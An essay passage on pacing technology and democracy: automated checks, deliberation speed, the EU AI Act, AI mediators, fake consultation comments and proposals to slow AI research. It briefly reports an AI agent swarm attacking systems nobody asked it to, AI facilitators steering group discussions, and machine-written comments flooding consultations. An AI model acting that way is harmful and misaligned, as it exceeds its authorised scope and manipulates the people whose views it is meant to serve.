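A second check helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 1 error in 100 gets past both. If the second check misses half the errors that the first misses, 5 in 100 do. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes overlap. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same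 wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Accountability is a separate limit. Someone who approves a case because a checker passed it hasn't reviewed that case. A manager can still be accountable for the checker as a whole if recent tests with planted errors have shown how often it misses them.

Where possible, an automated check should help people without taking over their decision. For its 2026 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI review that looked for gaps in their mathematics. The authors and the scheme's organisers saw the review but the committee that chose the papers did not, so authors could learn of a mistake without the AI influencing the committee's decision.

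### One queue, decision by decision

The fraud agency could divide its decision rights like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | The agency's director | The director publishes them with the expected number of mistakes |
| Dismiss a report and let the payment through | Software if the score is low and the customer's monthly total is under $1,000; otherwise a reviewer | Staff examine 300 automatic dismissals a week |
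| Hold a payment for a day | Software | The customer can ask a reviewer to release it |
| Freeze an account | A reviewer, after trying to call the customer | The freeze lapses after three days unless a second reviewer renews it |
| Escalate a case | Any reviewer, bank employee or customer | A person must read it, whatever its score |
| Stop the software | The duty manager, or an automatic rule | The last version that passed its tests takes over |
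| Reverse a decision | A reviewer who had no part in it; the director for a whole group of cases | The agency tells the customer the reason |

Suppose the software dismisses 10,000 reports a day, holds 1,600 payments and sends 400 cases to people. At half an hour each, the 400 cases take 200 hours. If customers contest one hold in ten and each call takes 15 minutes, that adds 40 hours. Checking 60 dismissals a day at ten minutes each takes 10 hours, and reviewing ten planted errors takes 5. The total is 255 hours, or 37 people working seven hours each. Spending ten minutes on each of the 12,000 reports would take 286 people.

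The agency can't easily cap the number of reports it accepts, because a bank that had used up its quota couldn't report a theft. It could charge banks a small fee per report, or publish how many of each bank's reports turn out to be about harmless activity.

The automatic stop also needs a threshold. Say the director accepts one wrong dismissal in 300, and the software stops whenever a weekly sample contains five or more wrong dismissals. At the accepted rate, this would happen by chance about once in five years. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, the software would stop in the first week about 94 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, it would stop in fewer than one week in five, so the duty manager should also watch for several bad weeks in a row.

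At one in 300, the software still wrongly lets through about 33 customers' payments a day, and the agency can't reverse those once the money has gone. The director could lower the figure by holding more payments, which would annoy more honest customers, or by asking for a bigger budget.

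## Can public deliberation keep up with fast technical change?

The director of a fraud agency can change a threshold in an afternoon. Deciding whether the agency should have the power to freeze accounts at all takes much longer, because that decision belongs to the public and its representatives. They make it through deliberation, which means exchanging reasons before deciding together.

Ireland's decision on abortion took about 18 months. A citizens' assembly of 99 people, selected to resemble the population, began studying the constitution's near-total ban in November 2016. Over five weekends, members questioned doctors, lawyers and campaigners and talked in small groups before voting in April 2017. A parliamentary committee worked on their recommendations until December, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban by about two to one.

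### Where the time goes

Gathering views is slow because people first have to find out that a question exists and how it affects them. Giving reasons also takes time, since everyone has to listen. If each person speaks for three minutes, ten people need half an hour and a thousand need 50 hours. People also need time to reconsider after hearing an objection they hadn't thought of, and a proposal usually has to change before a majority will support it.

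Some of this time is wasted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States revised the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years. Weighing the arguments doesn't take that long, so better administration could probably have saved several of those years. Organisers lose nothing by translating documents, transcribing hearings and grouping similar comments as fast as their tools allow.

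The weeks between a draft law and a hearing are useful because they give a trade union time to consult its members and a small charity time to find someone who understands the subject.

### Rosa's theory of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the best-known theory of why politics seems to be running late. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, he distinguishes three forms of acceleration:

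- Technical acceleration makes transport, communication and production faster.
- The acceleration of social change means that jobs, family arrangements and political loyalties last for less time.
- The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more into each day and feel short of time.

Rosa explains that faster technology often doesn't give people more free time because they do more with it. If people send three times as many messages and write each one twice as fast, they spend one and a half times as long writing. Ranger (2020), in *Slow Down! Digital Deceleration Towards A Socialist Social Media*, retells Rosa's example of someone who used to spend two hours a week answering half a dozen letters. Email could halve that time, but the person now spends the same two hours answering forty or fifty emails while more arrive. In an overloaded review office, more cases likewise use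 up the time that faster work saves.

Rosa calls the political result desynchronisation. The economy and technology speed up, but democratic decisions still need time for argument and compromise, so politics falls behind what it is supposed to govern. This is a rate-of-change mismatch across a whole society. Van Kersbergen builds on Rosa's theory in a research plan, *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, and adds that the number of decisions rises while the time for each shrinks. He thinks governments then have to choose between bypassing democratic procedures and solving problems too late.

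### Does speed favour presidents over parliaments?

The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in a 2004 book that acceleration also changes who decides. Under the traditional separation of powers, legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge past events, and the executive deals with the present. When the future becomes hard to predict, a legislature struggles to write rules that will last. It may pass vague laws and leave the details to ministers, or do nothing while a president acts. Van Kersbergen expects executives and courts to gain most from this.

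Donald Trump issued 140 executive orders in the first 100 days of his second term, according to Aarhus University's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?*. This is good evidence that an executive can act faster than a legislature, but weak evidence that technology forced it to, because many of the orders concerned long-standing disputes, such as immigration, that could have waited for Congress.

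Leaders may also create the hurry themselves. International IDEA's *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding* (2026) warns that rules on parliamentary time can "accelerate, truncate or suffocate debate". Changing these rules appeals to would-be autocrats because few voters notice. In *Il faut donner du temps au temps*, the Swiss legal scholar Markus Müller makes the milder argument that lawmakers often create their own time pressure.

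### Is politics really falling behind?

Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, argues that politicians partly choose what Rosa and others treat as unavoidable. Governments struggle with climate change and ageing populations, which develop slowly, yet they can regulate some fast-moving investments quite well. Politicians also influence how urgent a problem seems. A mayor can promise quick answers in public while consulting at length in private. Saward accepts that speed can weaken a government, but he thinks this depends on the case.

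Other critics doubt that anyone has measured acceleration properly. Van Kersbergen accepts that the theory relies too much on anecdotes and doesn't establish which kinds of acceleration cause the others. He mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but people can try a free website without changing how they live. His project plans to measure the pace of change in eight democracies.

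The time a parliament takes to pass a law is easier to count. Karow (2018), in *Das beschleunigte Parlament*, gives averages for Germany, from a bill's introduction in parliament to its publication as law:

| Parliament | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| 1949–53 | 199 |
| 1972–76 | 266 |
| 1990–94 | 210 |
| 2002–05 | 159 |
| 2009–13 | 157 |
| 2013–17 | 137 |

German lawmaking has become faster since the 1970s, as one would expect if parliament were responding to outside pressure. But the number of laws passed per day hardly changed between 1990 and 2017, so these figures don't show decisions piling up. The governing parties also held about 80 per cent of the seats in the last parliament of that period, and a weak opposition could explain some of the speed.

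The government marked 26 per cent of the laws in that parliament as urgent, up from 10 per cent in the one before. On average, urgent laws passed only eight days sooner than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. An urgent label may become less effective when a quarter of all laws carry it.

Germany may not be typical. *Time Rules and Time Budgets in Legislatures* (2019) found no evidence of ever-faster lawmaking in five lower chambers, though it describes its analysis as tentative. Counting days in parliament also leaves out the government's preparation. In Switzerland, preparation takes up more than two-thirds of the 51 months needed on average to change a law, according to official figures quoted by Wyss (2014) in *Gesetzgebung unter Zeitdruck und Zugzwang*.

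Averages also don't show which steps lawmakers shorten. A law can take months to pass while the people who might find its mistakes have only days to review it. The campaign group Mehr Demokratie found that in 87 per cent of the German procedures it examined, members of parliament had at most two days between a committee's recommendation and the final debate. *Empfehlungen zur Verbesserung der Gesetzgebungsverfahren* (2025) reports that in nearly two-thirds of the cases the group assessed, outside associations had less than 20 working days to comment on a draft.

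### A law that changed while the models did

The European Union wrote its AI Act during a period of unusually fast technical change:

| Date | The law | The technology |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes rules based on what each system is for | GPT-3 is less than a year old |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position and leave most rules on general-purpose AI for later | ChatGPT is a week old |
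| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for the models behind chatbots | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | Several companies sell rival models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Models can handle text, images and speech |
| July 2026 | Amendments postpone the rules for high-risk systems | Agents carry out long tasks on their own |

The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. With the postponement, its human oversight requirement will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it, which supports Rosa's view.

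If the EU had passed the original text of its AI Act within a year, the law would have had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still debating it when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add such rules. The delay left people without protection for longer, but it made the law more relevant.

The EU can also move faster when it wants to. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. Delaying a duty is simpler than designing one, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it supports Saward's point about political choice. The end of the original negotiations also supports it. After more than two and a half years, negotiators settled the most disputed points in about 36 hours of talks, partly because they wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections.

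The Act also lets officials update some details without a new law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change that number, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months. This moves power to the executive, as Scheuerman predicted, but elected representatives can still block a change if they have time to do so.

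### Amodei on AI and legislation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares legislators to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

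Amodei doesn't think legislators should simply have acted sooner. Governments have grave powers, and he thinks they usually shouldn't use them hastily. In 2023 and 2024 it was also unclear what form the main risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the effort. A company can rewrite such a policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

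Anthropic first supported laws that made AI companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block their release. Starting with disclosure gives legislators evidence before they write detailed rules, but this approach works only if they can act on it before serious harm occurs.

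For medicines, Amodei worries more that regulators will hold back useful inventions. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to produce many more of them. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a computer simulation in place of an experiment, so that they finish the slow work of agreeing on a standard before the applications arrive.

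Amodei runs one of the companies that set the pace of AI development, so he helps create the gap he describes. Slowing that development would also narrow the gap. His forecasts may be wrong, but a legislature that waits to find out may have to write its rules in a crisis.

### Can an AI mediator save time?

The best-known test of AI in public deliberation is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in Britain in experiments with 5,734 participants. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

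1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election using these predictions and shows the group the leading statements.
4. People rank the statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and people vote again.

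In 75 groups, a randomly chosen participant also wrote statements and received a bonus for any that the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the person's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced mediator.

The researchers also scored each group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group that split 80 to 20 would score 60. Scores rose by about eight points after AI mediation, but they didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

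The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes. But each question took about 15 minutes, because participants had to write, read and rank. *Habermolt* (2026) likewise argues that AI mediation in general speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants'.

An AI mediator could save much more time in a large group. A person would need more than four hours to read a thousand opinions of average length. Tessler and colleagues think newer models could handle that many, but their experiments used groups of no more than five people.

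They also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. But the assembly heard from no experts and had about 20 minutes for each question, whereas Ireland's spent five weekends on one. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so a group could quickly agree on something false.

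*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view. Their AI also gave minority opinions slightly more than proportional weight after the criticism stage. The objection still applies if officials treat a popular statement as proof that the public has settled a question. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30 per cent of rounds.

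### When discussion only seems better

A later study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), found less benefit. In it, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but participants still preferred having one. They most often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. The AI facilitators also measurably steered the groups.

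The two studies tested different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. The Habermas Machine drafted statements for people to criticise, while the charity study's AI joined a live conversation. The results show that an institution can't judge a deliberation by asking whether people liked it.

A more radical way to save time is to let AI agents deliberate for people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares discussions between language models with discussions between people. The two groups' arguments scored almost the same for quality, at 2.94 and 2.98 out of 4. But before discussion, people averaged 18.8 on a measure of how far apart their views were, while the models averaged about 6.5. Someone reading a transcript of the models' discussion might think the debate was good without noticing that most of the disagreement found among people was missing.

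Agents trained on the opinions of particular people might disagree more. But even if the agents imitated these people perfectly, the people themselves would be no better informed and would have had no chance to change their minds.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Automation also makes it easy to flood a public consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million under real people's names, mostly without their consent. A college student who supported the rules had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

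Most of those comments were easy to group because they repeated the same phrases, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a plan to change Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, until he told officials what he had done and asked them to withdraw his comments. In a test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell his comments from real ones.

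Agencies can ignore the number of comments, since a consultation isn't a vote, and they can use software to group copies of the same argument. Invented experiences are a worse problem. Officials ask for comments partly to learn how a rule would affect people they have never met, and a false story about losing insurance could mislead them however carefully they read it.

Checking commenters' identities would help, but it could deter immigrants, whistleblowers and others who have reason to fear the government. Officials could also phone a random sample of commenters. Citizens' assemblies avoid most of the problem because organisers choose whom to invite, so sending more messages doesn't get anyone more seats. Members could still bring arguments that a chatbot wrote, but other members could question those arguments.

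### Which parts can people speed up?

Automation is safest where people can check and reject its work. Participants can tell whether a summary misrepresents their opinions if the organisers give them time to read it. The Habermas Machine's criticism stage added a few minutes to each round, but participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

Reconsidering is different because it changes a person's mind or gives them a firmer reason to keep their view. It doesn't always take long. *Slowness, Speed and Democracy* disputes the idea that democracy is always slow, and notes that one person's story can overturn a lifetime's assumptions. But nobody can reconsider on someone else's behalf. If software predicted a vote correctly and officials cancelled the debate, the losing side would have had no chance to persuade anyone and would have less reason to accept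 the result.

Legislatures can make better use of slow deliberation by focusing it on questions that will last. A regulatory threshold of 10^25 calculations for training a model may be out of date within a few years, so officials should be able to change it quickly, subject to a veto. A parliament can take two years to decide whether people should be able to challenge a machine's decision, because the answer doesn't depend on which model made it.

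## Should technology be held to the pace that people and institutions can manage?

Spending two years on a question with lasting consequences is worthwhile for a parliament only if its decision can still make a difference. In that time, a technology may spread through every school and office, and removing it may cost too much. Pacing is meant to prevent this by limiting how fast people develop, adopt or operate a technology.

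Cars show the difference between pacing a technology's operation, its adoption and its development. A speed limit paces operation by restricting how fast people drive. Singapore has paced adoption since 1990 by auctioning a limited number of permits to own a car. Neither rule paces development, because engineers can still design faster cars.

Slower operation gives people time to react or keeps a queue short, as arXiv hopes to do with its limit of two papers a month. Slower adoption would have given councils time to write rules for e-scooters. Slower development gives everyone more time, but it is the least selective of the three because it delays good uses along with bad ones.

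### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu" (at the same rate) with the machines' performance. He reasoned that power over a machine isn't enough to prevent a disaster, because people also need to know when to use that power. He compared people who lack this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because the body sends no information about its position.

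Understanding a machine can take longer than the machine takes to finish its task, so people may find out what went wrong only when they can no longer change the result. Wiener mentioned a driver who can't brake before hitting a wall. In his other, much slower example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

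Instead of slowing the machine down, people could study it faster or settle its purpose more carefully before they start it. Wiener recommended being "quite sure" of the purpose when nobody can interfere later. Circuit breakers follow the same principle, because people set their rules in advance.

People also use many things safely without understanding how they work. Chemists began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it works in 1971. Doctors didn't need his explanation to find a safe dose. Wiener's argument is therefore more convincing if "understanding" means knowing how a machine will behave, which people can often learn by testing it.

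Testing works less well for a machine that changes. Wiener described a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also rejected the assumption that using new scientific powers faster is always better, because a scientist sees only a small part of a process that takes generations.

### The American driver at five miles an hour

In *Energy and Equity* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich argued that beyond a certain speed, transport takes more time and freedom from people than it gives them.

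Illich calculated that a typical American man devoted 1,600 hours a year to his car. This included driving, sitting in traffic and parking, but also the working hours that paid for the car, fuel, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travelled 7,500 miles:

7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours ≈ 4.7 miles per hour

This is only slightly faster than walking, and it takes up more than a quarter of his waking hours. Illich estimated that societies in rich countries spend 28 per cent of their time on traffic, compared with 3 to 8 per cent in places without a transport industry.

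The 1,600 hours seem too high. At 25 miles an hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. Even if traffic jams and parking took another 300, the driver would have to work 1,000 hours to pay for the car, half of a full-time year, to reach that total.

The method is more useful than the figure. Let v be the vehicle's speed, k its cost per mile and w the traveller's hourly pay after tax. Each mile then takes:

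1/v + k/w hours

The first part is travelling time and the second is working time. The table shows the effective speed for three travellers, assuming that a car costs 80 cents a mile and a bicycle 10 cents.

| Hourly pay | Bicycle at 10 mph | Car at 30 mph | Car at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9.1 mph | 8.8 mph | 10.3 mph |
| $20 | 9.5 mph | 13.6 mph | 17.6 mph |
| $100 | 9.9 mph | 24.2 mph | 40.5 mph |

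Doubling the car's speed adds 16 miles an hour for the best-paid traveller and 1.5 for the worst-paid. This gap supports part of Illich's claim that using more energy beyond the threshold increases inequality.

The table shows no threshold, though, because a faster car still helps everyone a little. Illich's argument needs the further premise that shops and jobs move further apart once most people drive. If cars triple people's speed and every journey becomes three times the distance, drivers save no time and people without cars can no longer reach the shops. Illich called this a radical monopoly because cars make walking impractical rather than just competing with it.

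Illich put the threshold at about 15 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a bicycle. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because an ambulance is valuable for going faster and many people moved to the suburbs for more space. But Illich left the final choice of a limit to each community, which would have to decide how much inequality and hurry to accept in exchange for speed.

Email has become a radical monopoly in much the same way, because it is now hard to apply for a job without an email address.

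### Time to object

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a letter setting out Catholic teaching, links a slower pace to accountability and political participation. This is similar to Rosa's worry about desynchronisation, but it is a moral claim about what people owe each other.

People can hold someone to account for a decision only if they can find out who made it and still get it changed. They can take part in making it only while more than one option remains open. If a company or ministry puts a system into general use before either is possible, the public can only comment on something that has already happened. Whoever introduces the system should therefore leave enough time for both. This argument doesn't depend on religious belief.

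Queensland's seatbelt cameras fit this argument well. They produced fines for almost three years before the state had an AI policy, and may have saved lives in that time. Their accuracy mattered, but drivers also had a claim to help decide how much the state should photograph them.

The argument for holding technology to a pace people can manage doesn't establish how long they should wait, and opponents of a technology can always ask for another consultation. It is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse. It is weaker when a city tries a new traffic camera for six months and then removes it, because residents have plenty of opportunity to object.

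### Time to make AI safer

The current debate is mostly about AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories believe AI could soon do AI research itself, and that its abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They want industry, governments and society to have "the option to buy time".

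The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks only for the ability to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet, and that its signatories disagree among themselves. The narrow request made the letter easier to sign, but it also limits what the number of signatures can prove.

Two months later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the letter, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. One is that AI has sped up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents did little damage, but Amodei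 fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

Some evidence supports the first reason. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a research project on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time. Anthropic ran the project itself, and this is a single comparison with only two people, so it doesn't show how much faster AI research as a whole has become.

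Amodei also has to show that extra time would be useful. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then couldn't scheme or act on their own, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to examine. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger, and that the public also needs time to discuss how to use the technology.

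Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

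*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turns the plan into an outline for a law. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model with the help of its newest one, and that the previous model works half as fast. Under a 75-day wait, the company starts with the older model and completes 37.5 days' worth of work. It does the remaining 82.5 days' worth with the newer model, so the whole job takes 157.5 days. If the wait lasts w days and the older model works at a fraction r of the newer one's speed, the delay for each model is:

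w × (1 − r)

If the older model is 90 per cent as fast as the new one, a 75-day wait delays development by only 7.5 days. The rule therefore slows development most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters. The 75-day wait also limits a chain in which each model helps build the next to fewer than five links a year.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the overall effect with a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

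| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Nobody has tried such a rule, so the figures depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

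Even so, they show that the wait would add only a few months unless the agency extended it considerably, whereas Amodei wants an extra year or two. His outline includes other sources of delay, such as government power to block a dangerous model, but nobody can calculate in advance how much time those would add.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. If runaway improvement took six more generations of models, as he optimistically assumes, the waits would add at most 84 days.

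The experiment may still be worth running. Lifland, who would prefer a pause, thinks it would give companies useful practice. It would also show whether outsiders can tell if a company is keeping its promise. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Because research continued in the meantime, Lifland estimates, using a computer model, that the delay postponed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

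### How would anyone measure the right pace?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies. He distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into development. Safety gates stop development until a model meets a standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time.

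Each type of limit has its own measurement problem. Officials can count computer chips, but a company might record research done on them as work for customers. A safety gate needs a test that everyone trusts, but Lifland thinks the science of assessing AI risk is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. A speed limit needs a unit of progress. Under Amodei's proposal, someone would have to decide when a new model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the limit by releasing many small improvements instead of one large one.

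Measuring what people can manage is even harder. A licensing office can compare the hours its cases need with the hours its reviewers have, but there is no such total for a whole society. Courts might be coping well while schools are overwhelmed, and a legislature that has fallen behind on a subject has no visible backlog if nobody has introduced a bill. Critics and sellers of a technology can therefore disagree about whether society is ready for it, with no measurement to settle the question.

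Narrower measures would help because they don't require a judgement about society as a whole. A government could measure how long its agencies take to investigate an incident, or how soon after a product's release it is first independently tested. If companies release a new model every three months and testers need five months to test each one, the testers are falling behind. These measures would not settle whether to slow the releases or hire more testers.

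### What people lose by waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, each month of delay will lead to many more deaths.

Let b be the number of lives a technology would save each year and d the delay in years. Suppose the delay reduces the chance of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would kill H people. Judged by lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if:

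Δp × H > b × d

For example, suppose a technology would save a million lives a year but could cause a disaster that would kill 100 million people. Over a six-month delay, 500,000 people would die whom the technology would have saved, so the delay is justified only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who disagree about pacing AI often disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the extra time would achieve nothing should oppose even a short delay.

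The harm from a delay also depends on what people delay. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones, so a hospital could use the new model straight away. Patients would lose out only if the wait delayed later models. A limit on adoption would also keep the existing model from them.

Leicht adds that a modest limit now may prevent a much harsher one later. If rapid progress frightens politicians before anyone has designed a careful rule, he expects them to shut down a laboratory or ban new models. Someone who wants the benefits of AI quickly could support pacing for that reason. His prediction might be wrong, since a government that has set up the laws and agencies for a small slowdown may find it easier to impose a large one.

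### Rivals who don't slow down

Two companies might both prefer to slow down together, but if one slowed alone, it would lose customers and staff to the other. Each would therefore do better by continuing at full speed, whatever its rival did, and both would go faster than either wanted. This is why the employees ask in their letter for ways to pace the whole industry rather than for one company to set an example.

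An agreement to slow AI would need a way to detect cheating. Scientific American reports that when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for a slowdown, it said that the leading companies would have to take part and that there must be a credible way to show they had slowed. The magazine also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that Anthropic's call was genuine.

Countries have the same problem. Suppose one country is nine months ahead and slows to half speed while its rival keeps going at full speed. The rival catches up after 18 months. By then the leader has spent 18 months on nine months' worth of work, so slowing down has gained it nine months. A country that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind.

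Amodei thinks the United States has time for sensible precautions, especially if it keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, and that an international agreement is therefore probably essential. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Leicht expects American politicians to restrict AI if they become alarmed enough, whether or not there is an agreement with China.

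The objection is much weaker for operation and adoption. A city can limit the speed of delivery robots on its pavements without other cities' agreement, and a hospital can introduce a tool gradually even if the hospital across town does not.

### Do limits protect the companies that propose them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argues that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that a business making many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

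Simple arithmetic supports Sacks's point about the burden on small companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing young firms that don't work at the frontier. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting small companies that make such models would spare them the cost but leave a gap in the rules.

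His charge applies less well to the waiting period than to audits. A wait costs little to administer, and it begins when a company has trained a significantly better model, so the leading companies would wait most often. That would give those behind them a chance to catch up.

Another concern is who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of his article, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks.

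Amodei's second essay accepts much of this and calls for legal requirements. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from it saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to shield itself would probably not ask for either. Still, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to go faster. By December 2, 2026, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new law and no real enforcement.

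### Is adoption slow enough already?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society needs a new way to slow technology down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. A laboratory can invent methods quickly, but the other two steps take years or decades because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to rearrange their work and satisfy regulators.

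Factories took about forty years to reorganize around electricity. Owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. If AI spreads at a similar rate, institutions will have time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict development.

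This argument is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm and someone has to give permission. A hospital can't replace its doctors overnight, however good a new model is. The argument is weaker for software that people can start using without permission. Students were writing essays with ChatGPT before most schools had a policy on it.

AI research itself is probably the most important exception. A company that builds a better model can use it in its own research the same day. It doesn't need a regulator's approval, and its staff already know how to work with AI. The usual brakes on adoption are therefore weakest where Amodei wants to add one. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since faster research might still reach hospitals and factories slowly, but their examples from other industries are poor evidence about what will happen inside AI laboratories.

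### Could institutions speed up instead?

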